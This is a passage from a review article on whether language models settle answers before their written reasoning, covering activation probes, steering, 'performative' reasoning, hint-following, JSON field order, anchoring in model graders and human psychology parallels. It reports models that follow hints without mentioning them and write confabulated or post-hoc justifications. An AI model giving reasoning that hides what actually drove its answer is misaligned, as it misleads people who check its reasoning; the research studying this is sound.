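In one experiment, Qwen3-4B judged whether the sum of four numbers was even and replied in five lines, with the verdict last. The verdict became readable after 43 tokens on average, and the model's preference had settled about 17 tokens earlier. It got every question right. In a second task, the model judged whether the first two numbers added up to more than the last two. The verdict became readable after 37 tokens, but the preference had settled 31 tokens earlier, almost as soon as the reply began. Accuracy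 on this task was 84 per cent. The model may have been able to guess quickly which sum was larger, while working out whether a total is even requires all four numbers.

In eight of the wrong replies, the model's preference settled on the wrong answer well before the model stated it. δ also depends on which phrases the researchers choose to stand for "yes" and "no", and the definition works only for questions with a short list of possible answers. Some of the lead on the even-number task may just be the time the model needed to finish the required lines after it had done the calculation.

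The definition also explains why restarting a model partway through its own reply can be a misleading test. If a program always picks the most likely next token, restarting the model from any point reproduces the rest of the reply exactly. The answer then always matches the original, whether or not the model committed to it early. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring probabilities, and Wang and Zhu avoid it by sampling their continuations at random.

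### Finding the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for a model's eventual answer inside the network before the model had written any reasoning. They used five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of yes-or-no questions. The models had to decide whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether a social action is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

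They first checked whether the answers needed the reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct replies and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the answer changed at most 20 per cent of the time. The main exception was Gemma 2 9B on the sports questions, where the answer changed 52 per cent of the time. They then replaced the reasoning with an altered version that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, this changed 52 to 78 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. The models could settle on an answer to those questions without any reasoning, but bad reasoning still often changed it.

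Next came the probes. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the network's activations at the colon, the last token before the reasoning. They let the model finish 500 training questions and sorted the recorded activations by the answer it eventually gave. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

w = average activation before a "yes" − average activation before a "no"

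This gives a direction, w, in activation space. For a new question, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between w and the activations at the colon. A higher score predicts "yes". The options A and B appeared in random order, so the probe had to predict the content of the answer and not just a letter.

They evaluated the scores with a measure called AUC. Take one question that the model went on to answer "yes" and one that it answered "no". The AUC is the probability that the probe gives the first a higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On 500 new questions per task, the best probe for each model scored as follows:

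| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social actions | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

On most tasks, the final answer was almost fully predictable before the reasoning began, but logical deduction was the exception. Cox and colleagues explain that the models were probably working out the answer as they wrote, since reasoning improved accuracy most on this task. The results for individual models fit this explanation less well. Gemma 2 9B gained more from reasoning on logical deduction than any other model, going from 65 to 90 per cent correct, but its answers on that task were the easiest to predict. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning, and its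 answers were the hardest to predict.

A high AUC also doesn't prove that the model's answer is settled. If a sentence puts an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, the network may represent the anachronism as soon as it processes the sentence. A probe that detects this representation will predict the answer very well, even if the network has not yet used it to compute the answer "yes". Cox and colleagues largely accept this. When they translated the probe directions into words, the directions for anachronisms gave words such as "impossible" rather than "yes" or "no". They therefore suggest that the probes detect a general concept that is usually enough to determine the answer.

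### Pushing the model toward the other answer

To test whether the direction w influences the answer, the researchers steered the models by adding a multiple of w to their activations at every token of the reasoning and answer. They pushed a model toward "yes" on questions it had correctly answered "no", and toward "no" on those it had correctly answered "yes". Any large disturbance might garble the reasoning and change some answers, so they repeated the test with pushes of equal size in random directions at right angles to w.

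Pushing along w changed more answers than pushing in a random direction for every model and task. Strong random pushes also changed about half of the answers, the rate expected from a model guessing between two options. The advantage of w was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes changed fewer of their answers.

The steered models often wrote reasons that supported the answer they were steered toward. In one sports question about Lionel Messi, the unsteered model stated a true premise and correctly called the sentence implausible. When steered toward "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and called the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call such invented premises confabulation. In other replies, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. In one question, the model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a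 stand and had to judge whether it was plausible that limes were the cheapest. The steered model wrote, "We know limes are the cheapest", but then called the statement implausible.

The Messi reply looks like post-hoc rationalisation, because steering changed the argument and the answer together. The limes reply suggests that the answer can change without passing through the written reasoning. Both patterns were less common than plain incoherence. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the reasoning behind the changed answers, and a random sample of 200 cases contained 47 confabulations, 40 conclusions that didn't follow and 108 replies with both faults. The size of the third group makes it harder to rule out that steering often worked by damaging the reasoning in general.

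The researchers found w before the reasoning but applied it throughout the reply, including at the tokens where the model wrote its answer, so part of the effect may have come from pushing the final word directly. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest stopping the push just before the answer, which would show whether a changed argument is enough to change the conclusion.

The effect mostly disappeared in a reasoning model. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, where it was still above 0.9. Steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason at length rely more on what they write. One model and one steering method are limited evidence for that, but the result shows that activations can contain information about an answer without controlling the answer.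 Two other studies found the same. Zhang and colleagues could shift δ by editing activations but could not reliably change the verdict, and Okcu and colleagues influenced the agent's moves much more by replacing its reasoning text than by editing its activations.

### Easy and hard questions in large reasoning models

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in *Reasoning Theater*, which has the most informative results on large reasoning models. At each step of the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: using a probe, forcing the model to answer early, and having a second language model read the text so far. The second model could reply "N/A" if the text did not yet point to an answer. A probe applied to one token at a time did little better than chance, so they used one that combines activations from all the tokens so far.

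On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the academic knowledge test, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader needed much more text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how quickly the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose. A difference near zero means that the activations and the text revealed the answer at the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat behind its activations even on the harder questions.

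Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model continues as if undecided after its answer is settled. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted the eventual answer with more than 90 per cent confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 the model mentioned the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction and the answer in the text both changed.

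Training can explain this "performative" behaviour without assuming that the models write for an audience. As the paper also notes, training rewards these models for correct final answers and does little to discourage unnecessary text.

The probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout 215 of 522 replies to the easier questions. The text in those replies backtracked or reconsidered about half as often per step as in the others. The abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" when the probe shows large shifts overstates this two-to-one difference. Backtracking and reconsidering are still useful signs that a model is uncertain, though they sometimes appear when it isn't.

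Smaller models related to DeepSeek-R1 showed less sign of settling early on their answers to the same questions. This suggests that early settling comes partly from ability, since a model that can answer a question directly has less to work out. As models improve, more questions may become like the easy ones here. For such questions, the reasoning takes extra time but does little harm if the early answer is right. If the early answer is wrong, the reasoning may not correct it, and a reader could mistake the reasoning for a real check.

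### When a hint settles the answer

The studies of written reasons found that models often follow a hint without mentioning it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to predict this from the models' activations. They gave each question, with and without a hint, to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and marked a reply as motivated if the hint had changed the model's answer to the hinted option. They left out replies that mentioned the hint.

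One of the three hints reproduces answer-first order almost exactly. The prompt contained an earlier reply from the model, "The answer is (A)", followed by a user request to explain its reasoning and give a final answer. This hint changed more answers than the other two, which were an expert's suggestion and a tag in the question's formatting that marked the correct choice.

A probe on the activations from before the first word of reasoning predicted which replies would be motivated, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.82. This early probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the entire reasoning, at distinguishing motivated replies from those that would have given the hinted answer anyway. A probe at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano. The comparison puts GPT-5-nano at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers had already removed the replies whose text revealed the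 hint.

The early probe may also have detected uncertainty rather than a settled answer. Hints are most effective on questions where the model is uncertain, so a probe that measured only uncertainty would still predict some of the motivated replies. Such a probe would identify cases where the model was easy to sway, without showing that the hint had already changed its answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could identify the option named in the hint. In one set of tests on Qwen3-8B, it was right 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning, close to chance (25 per cent) in the middle, and 95 per cent at the end. High accuracy at the start is expected because the model had just read the hint. The rise at the end suggests that the network represents the hinted option again when it is about to answer, even if the text never mentions it. This does not necessarily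 mean that the model follows the hint, because the probe could also identify the hinted option at the end of replies that rejected it.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation more directly by mapping which internal features influenced which others as a model produced its reply. Cox and colleagues recount that Lindsey's team found an instance in which the model derived its answer directly from the prompt and not from the steps it had written. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, describes such cases as a planted answer biasing the reasoning in its favor. The traced case is strong evidence that a model can work backward from a hint, but one case can't show how often this happens.

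### The car-wash question in Qwen3-8B

The car-wash question includes no planted answer, so any early commitment to walking must come from the question itself. Jo asked Qwen3-8B the 100-metre version under five system prompts, with thinking on and off, and collected 210 replies. The model recommended walking in 194 replies, driving in 10, and neither clearly in the other 6.

Thinking barely helped. With thinking on, nine of 105 replies were correct, and only one correct reply came with it off. One system prompt stated that the car was parked in the user's driveway, but the model still recommended walking at least 85 per cent of the time. Another made the model set out the situation and the task before the action, a structure that had helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 a lot in Jo's first study. With that prompt, Qwen recommended walking every time, with or without thinking. Writing the reasoning first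 helps little if it doesn't reach the deciding fact. In one reply, the hidden thinking came close with "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe..." but didn't develop the point.

Jo nearly reached the opposite conclusion, that thinking helps. In the first run, which limited replies to 1,024 tokens, the share that recommended walking was clearly lower with thinking on. Most of the apparent improvement came from replies that the limit cut off during thinking, before the model recommended anything. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the improvement disappeared.

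Jo then tested whether the model's coming answer could be read from its activations just before the answer appeared in the output. Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations, and asked it, "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" The oracle's output was "walk" in 15 of 22 cases (68 per cent) for the car-wash replies, and in 4 of 23 cases (17 per cent) for activations from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic.

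The oracle's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. As a check, Jo also used activations from the moment when the model had just written its recommendation to walk. The oracle identified that recommendation in 11 of 16 replies with the question above, but in only 2 of 16 when the question was "What answer is this model going to give?" Because the oracle often missed an answer the model had just written, it can't give strong evidence about answers the model hasn't written yet.

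Six of the 22 replies went on to recommend driving, and the oracle output "walk" for five of them. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that most open models favour "walk" as the next word after the question. But the oracle may instead have detected that the text was about a short trip on foot. Jo ruled out the simplest version of this explanation, that the oracle repeats nearby words, because it often output "walk" even when the activations came from the word "drive". The unrelated prompts can't rule out the broader version because none of them involved travel.

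A better comparison would use a question about a car wash 50 kilometres away, where the model should favour driving from the start. If the oracle output "drive" for that question and "walk" for the original, it would be detecting the model's preference, but if it output "walk" for both, it would be detecting only the topic.

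## Evidence from production prompts and automated graders

Researchers wrote short prompts for most experiments on output order. A product's prompt is usually longer because developers keep adding rules about style, length and format. Some of those rules may unintentionally move the answer to the start of the reply. Jo found a possible case in InterviewMate, which coaches people during job interviews. It had once answered the car-wash question correctly, but in March 2026 it answered "walk".

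### The same four steps in two prompts

Jo put the 100-metre question to Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking off, under two system prompts. The short one had about ten lines and asked the model to work through the situation, task, action and result. The production prompt contained the same four steps among more than sixty lines. Jo ran it with two user profiles, one for a candidate interviewing at Anthropic and one for a candidate interviewing at OpenAI. Each version ran 20 times:

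| Prompt | Recommended driving | Noted that the car has to be there |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Production prompt, OpenAI profile | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Production prompt, Anthropic profile | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The short prompt then scored 100 out of 100 again. Jo concludes that the instruction to "lead with specifics" made the model state its conclusion before it worked through the four steps. Jo's main evidence is a reply that opens with "Short answer: Walk" and only later points out that the user has to drive because the car is getting washed.

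That reply came from a separate manual test at 50 metres with a third profile. In the scored trials, none of the 20 replies with the Anthropic profile mentioned the deciding premise, so the model missed it altogether instead of finding it too late. With the OpenAI profile, seven replies mentioned the premise, but only two of those counted as correct. The other five may have resembled the manual reply. Answering first could also explain why replies left out the premise, since a rationale that follows a wrong answer tends to omit whatever contradicts it. Several other features of the prompt could explain the omission too.

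The production prompt tells the model to act as a job candidate, gives it a work history, and repeats rules about quoting exact figures. It also asks for 30 to 60 words in most answers, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. The short prompt tells the model to consider all relevant factors. The suspect instruction, which reads in full "Lead with specifics, not generalities", is ambiguous because it asks for concrete detail and not necessarily for the conclusion. Jo also blames an instruction to put the "point first", but the printed prompt doesn't contain one.

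The two profiles shared all the built-in instructions but scored 0 and 6, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.02), so something besides the instruction about specifics affects the score. A cleaner test would change one line of the production prompt at a time, for example by removing the word limit or asking for the recommendation last. It would then count how many replies open with the answer. Jo's trial is still good evidence that a reasoning structure can work in a short prompt and fail in a long one, though the Qwen3-8B results showed that it doesn't always work in a short one.

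### When the output format puts the answer first

An output format can fix the order more firmly than a style rule can. Software that processes a model's reply often needs it in JSON, a text format with named fields such as "reason" and "answer". The developer lists the fields in a schema, and the model fills them in one after another. If "answer" comes first and the model isn't thinking beforehand, the reply is answer-first, even if the prompt asks for careful reasoning.

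In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether output formats make models reason worse. One task was to join the last letters of several words. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse in JSON mode, which guaranteed valid JSON but not the order of the fields, than when the prompt simply asked for JSON. The researchers found that every reply in JSON mode put the answer before the reason. Much of the drop on this task was therefore probably due to the model answering before it had written out any reasoning.

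JSON mode did little harm on tasks that asked for one of a few fixed labels, and it clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 medical diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that it helped by restricting the possible answers. In their tests, GPT-4o-mini scored 86 per cent on the last-letter task with a newer setting that enforces a full schema, compared with 76 per cent in JSON mode and 83 per cent in free text. On the GSM8K maths problems, it scored 92, 87 and 95 per cent respectively. Enforcing the field order may account for part of the improvement over JSON mode, but the newer setting also changed other things. Letting the model answer in ordinary prose and then converting the reply to JSON was about as accurate as free text for most models.

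Developers now have more control over the order, though the rules differ between companies. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide, the model writes fields in the order the schema lists them. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* page gives the same rule, except that required fields come before optional ones. If a developer lists an optional "reasons" field before a required "answer" field, Claude will write the answer first. Marking both as required prevents this. This can't happen with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI makes developers mark every field as required.

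Google's Gemini models used to follow the developer's field order less reliably. In a forum thread called *Output order in structured outputs*, a developer reports that Gemini filled in "primary_categories" before "reasoning", but put the reasons first when that field was named "explanation". Alphabetical order explains both results. A later thread, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, quotes Google documentation that gave alphabetical order as the default. Under that rule, a field called "answer" would come before "explanation", "rationale", "reasoning" or "steps". Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced that the models would follow the developer's order more closely.

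Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives developers a general rule to put reasons first. OpenAI's maths tutor example lists the steps before the final answer, but OpenAI advises developers to test which structure works best for each use. Anthropic explains how to control the order of fields without recommending one. It also warns that Claude may refuse to fill in a field that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. Longer reasoning belongs in Claude's thinking, which Anthropic says improves performance on complex tasks. Thinking comes before the structured reply, so the order of the fields should matter less when it is on.

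### Scores before and after reasons

Field order also matters for model graders, the language models that developers use to score or compare outputs. Graders rank chatbots, filter content and supply rewards during training, and they often return a score with reasons.

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, asked four GPT models to rate 25 sets of computer-generated dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The researchers had chosen sets with flaws such as repetition or contradictions. They asked for the score alone, the score followed by reasons, or the reasons followed by the score, and ran each version ten times on every set. These are the average scores for three of the models in one of the two JSON formats they tried:

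| Model | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

The older GPT-4 gave almost the same score whether it wrote reasons afterwards or none at all, but scored the dialogues about two points more severely when it wrote the reasons first. The newer GPT-4 showed almost no difference between the two orders, but it scored the dialogues about a point more severely when the prompt asked for reasons, even if the score came first. Reasons written after the score can't have influenced it, so the added severity may come from the prompt's instruction to "point out the issues".

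Chen and colleagues suggest that putting the reasons first gives a more comprehensive evaluation, but they did not compare the scores with human ratings, so the scores alone can't establish that. The dialogues did have problems, so 5.34 may be closer to the truth than 3.26. But a grader that has just listed every fault it can find may also exaggerate how serious they are, much as asking for quotations first may have made GPT-4's labels less accurate in Elbakian and Carton's experiments. Testing dialogues without flaws would help distinguish these explanations. If writing reasons first made those scores more severe too, at least part of the effect would be exaggeration.

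The prompt's special rules probably contributed to the gap. One told the grader to weigh the number of issues more heavily than their impact, and a grader that has written out a list can count the issues on it. When the researchers removed the rules and repeated the test on one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the differences between the versions shrank.

### Verdicts without reasons

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when graders give no reasons. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had graders compare every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. A consistent grader prefers the same answer both times. In the main experiment, the graders explained their comparison before giving a verdict. In a follow-up, they gave only the verdict.

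When the six answers came from models of very different ability, most graders became less consistent without reasons. When all six came from the same model and were hard to tell apart, inconsistency without reasons rose by 52 per cent for Qwen3-30B, while DeepSeek-V3 was stable or slightly more consistent. Feng and colleagues see this as a difference between weaker and stronger graders. In a separate test, having the grader write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair reduced inconsistency by 16 per cent.

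These results measure consistency, and a grader that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent but often wrong. Across the 13 models tested, though, less consistent graders tended to make more errors on questions with known answers. The follow-up removed the reasons instead of moving them after the verdict, but the effect on the verdict should be similar for a grader that doesn't think beforehand.

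### A random earlier score

Graders often see a text more than once. In one common arrangement, a grader rejects a draft, another model revises it, and the grader scores the new version, sometimes with the earlier score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether that score affects the new one. They had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as acceptance, under three conditions:

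- C0: the task, the text and the grading criteria.
- C1: the same, plus a note that the text is a revision.
- C2: the note, an attempt number and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number from 0 to just under 3.99, so it carried no information about the text, though the prompt presented it as real. The researchers made 192,000 calls, of which about 185,000 produced a usable score. The table shows the change from C0 to C2. Cohen's d is the change divided by the typical spread of the scores, so a small change can give a large d if a grader's scores vary little:

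| Grader | Change in score | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

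All the scores fell, and the drop was statistically significant for every grader except Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it replies, still scored the texts about a quarter of a point lower. The effect was weakest for code reviews. These are not the newest models, and with only 20 texts the averages could change considerably on other material.

The experiment can't show how much of the fall comes from the earlier score itself. Even C1 and C2 differ in more than the score, because C2 also adds an attempt number and lays out the information differently. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that isolating the score's effect would require the same layout with an irrelevant number in place of the score. All the earlier scores were also below the pass mark, so the grader might be moving toward the number it sees or marking down any text that seems to have failed before.

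If the value of the earlier score matters, a grader should give higher scores when the earlier score is higher. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, comparable to an anchoring index of 0.27. On one piece of creative writing, the first digit of the score was usually 5 in C0 and always 4 in C2, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The researchers call this a threshold-like response. But the average score in C2 was 4.36, and a change from 4.2 to 4.6 would leave the first digit the same, so the decimals may still have followed the earlier score.

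### Warnings and extra reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on the same summary. They instructed GPT-4.1 either to analyse each criterion before scoring or to disregard the earlier score and the revision details. The total effect was −0.43 with the ordinary prompt, −0.63 with the instruction to analyse and −0.46 with the instruction to disregard.

The analysis widened the gap between C0 and C2 by raising the C0 score from 4.25 to 4.46, while the C2 score stayed at about 3.82. It also nearly doubled the effect of each extra point in the earlier score, from 0.27 to 0.51 points. With the warning, GPT-4.1's scores no longer varied with the earlier score, but the summary still scored almost half a point lower in C2 than in C0. The model may have ignored the number but still treated the summary as one that had failed before.

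The warning worked better on real data from a system that checks whether marketing messages comply with the rules. People had sorted the messages into three categories, and GPT-4.1 now received an earlier wrong category instead of a score. On 222 messages that the original classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the right category 21.6 per cent of the time in C0 and 11.3 per cent in C2. On 219 messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers supplied a random wrong category. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent with the ordinary prompt, but only to 74.4 per cent with the warning.

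A warning can help with one task and fail on another, so developers would have to test it for each use. When the grader doesn't need the earlier verdict, leaving it out of the prompt is more reliable.

### Feedback from a previous judge

Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, separated the content of an earlier verdict from the layout around it. They tested Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, models that return a choice or score without writing any reasons. Each prompt said that a previous automated evaluator had rated the text either near the top or near the bottom of the scale. Only that statement changed, so the attempt number and layout that complicate C2 can't explain the difference. The table shows how much higher the scores were after the favourable statement, as a percentage of the scale, with 1,500 texts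 for each task:

| Task | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| How funny a headline is | 2.5 | 2.1 | 19.1 |
| How helpful a reply is | 11.8 | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| How relevant a summary is | 5.2 | 0.8 | 10.3 |

Every score moved toward the previous verdict, so an earlier judgment can influence a grader that writes no rationale. Some movement may be reasonable, because the prompt presented the verdict as real. But if a system counts the two judgments as independent, it will overstate any agreement between them, because the second partly repeats the first.

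The models also chose between pairs of texts after reading which one a previous evaluator had selected. This influenced them less than a claim that earlier readers had preferred one text by 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Running a grader several times may not reveal the influence of a previous verdict. Perplexity Decider's scores barely changed when Agrawal and Mamidi repeated identical requests, but its scores for headlines moved by almost a fifth of the scale depending on the previous verdict.

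## How people and models differ on the same tests

Researchers took many of the designs for their experiments on models from psychology, along with words such as "anchoring" and "rationalisation". The shared words suggest that people and models make the same mistake for the same reason, though psychologists still disagree about why people make it. Some of the classic findings in psychology have also held up better than others.

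### Anchoring in people

In Tversky and Kahneman's spinner experiment, paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the number. The same 1974 paper also describes anchoring without a supplied number. Two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had time for only the first few multiplications, so they seem to have anchored on their own unfinished calculation. Similarly, the models that Wang and Zhu stopped early sometimes gave an intermediate value as the final answer.

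Jacowitz and Kahneman asked 156 Berkeley students to estimate 15 quantities, giving anchors to 103 of the students and none to the other 53. Without an anchor, the median estimate for the length of the Mississippi was 800 miles. Students who had first compared the river with 70 miles gave a median of 300, and those who had compared it with 2,000 miles gave a median of 1,500. The medians differed by 1,200 miles and the anchors by 1,930, so the anchoring index for this question is 0.62. The overall index was about 0.49.

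This type of anchoring replicates very well. In 2014, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four of the questions with more than 5,000 people in 36 samples. The anchors had a significant effect in the expected direction on every question in every sample. The effects ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the original study. These effects aren't directly comparable, because the replication left out the comparison question and told participants that the quantity was above the low anchor or below the high one. This gave them real information about the answer, so some of the shift was reasonable.

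Later research gives weaker support for anchoring when the anchor is a random number, as in the famous spinner experiment. Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 results in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after they allowed for publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was random or appeared only in passing. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) covered 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept. It found a moderate overall effect, weaker than early studies had suggested, and a larger effect when the anchor was not random.

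### Adjustment or selective retrieval

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor, move toward a more plausible value and stop too soon. If so, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this prediction in four studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time. In two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two options to allow faster responses, the anchoring disappeared. The researchers recommend discarding this version of the theory, though they still think some form of adjustment is the most promising explanation.

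Another explanation is selective retrieval. Someone who considers whether the Mississippi is 2,000 miles long may think of facts that fit a long river, such as the number of states it crosses, and those facts influence the estimate. One experiment found that people took longer to give an estimate after comparing the quantity with an implausible anchor. Selective retrieval can explain this delay because people can reject an absurd number without recalling anything about the quantity, so they have to retrieve the facts afterwards. Later attempts to replicate a key result of the theory failed, but two preregistered negotiation experiments with 2,121 people found that selective retrieval helped explain how a first offer influences the reply.

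*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied many features of the task in a preregistered study of 1,968 people. Extreme anchors and a heavier mental load increased anchoring. Anchoring was weaker when anchors carried less information about the answer, and among people who felt they knew more about the subject. The results fitted explanations based on adjustment or random noise in people's judgments better than one based on selective retrieval.

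None of these explanations applies directly to a model that gives its estimate immediately. It writes no steps in which it could adjust away from the anchor, although its layers might do something equivalent. Selective retrieval seems more plausible for a model that reasons first, since an anchor in the prompt could make facts that fit it more likely to appear in the reasoning. This is a conjecture, and Huang and colleagues' count of how often DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor can't test it because the count doesn't cover the other facts the model recalled.

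### How people explain answers and choices

In 1976, Evans and Peter Wason gave separate groups different solutions to the same reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked them to justify it. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they were given and were generally confident in those reasons.

In a typical version of Wason's selection task, four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule. The correct choice is the vowel and the odd number, because only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule. According to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, about 4 per cent of people choose correctly, while 45 per cent choose the vowel and the even number.

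Evans and Wason's experiment is the human counterpart of giving a model different stated answers and comparing its rationales. It shows that people can argue for an answer they did not reach themselves. It is weaker evidence about how people explain their own answers, because participants were told that the solution was right and so had good reason to look for an argument to justify it.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 review describes one of their experiments, in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories about causes, much as an observer would, because they can't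 see the process that produced it.

Critics reply that position may have had only an indirect effect. Shoppers probably inspected the stockings from left to right, and each pair may have seemed slightly better than the one before. In that case, a shopper who said "the knit felt better" would be correctly reporting the immediate cause. The same ambiguity affects the experiments in which models follow a hint without mentioning it, because the hint may have changed which argument the model found.

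In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the one they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. Many gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected. One mentioned liking earrings, though the woman in the photograph they had originally chosen wore none.

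The researchers called this choice blindness and later found it with the taste of jam and the smell of tea. Some participants may have noticed a swap and said nothing out of politeness, but politeness doesn't easily explain the specific reasons they gave. The preferences were weak, so the results don't show that people would accept a swap in a choice they cared about.

In 1956, Jack Brehm published the classic experiment on how a choice changes later judgments. Women rated eight household products, such as a toaster, chose one of two to keep, and then rated all eight again. They usually rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower, particularly when their first ratings of the two had been close. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains this as a way to reduce discomfort. A woman who has chosen the toaster knows that the other product had advantages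 too, and she can reduce the conflict by valuing it less.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that part of this effect can arise even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman likes a toaster slightly more than a coffee maker but rates them equally because ratings are imprecise. She will probably choose the toaster, and her second ratings will on average favor it, but the choice only revealed a preference she already had. In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled experiments designed to avoid this problem and still found that choosing changes preferences. This supports Brehm's conclusion, although his own design could not establish it.

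Daryl Bem's self-perception theory offers an explanation that does not depend on discomfort. People may infer what they like from what they did, just as they would infer another person's preferences from that person's actions. A model might similarly use an earlier answer in the transcript as evidence about the right answer, without any motive to defend it.

### Known facts and invented quantities

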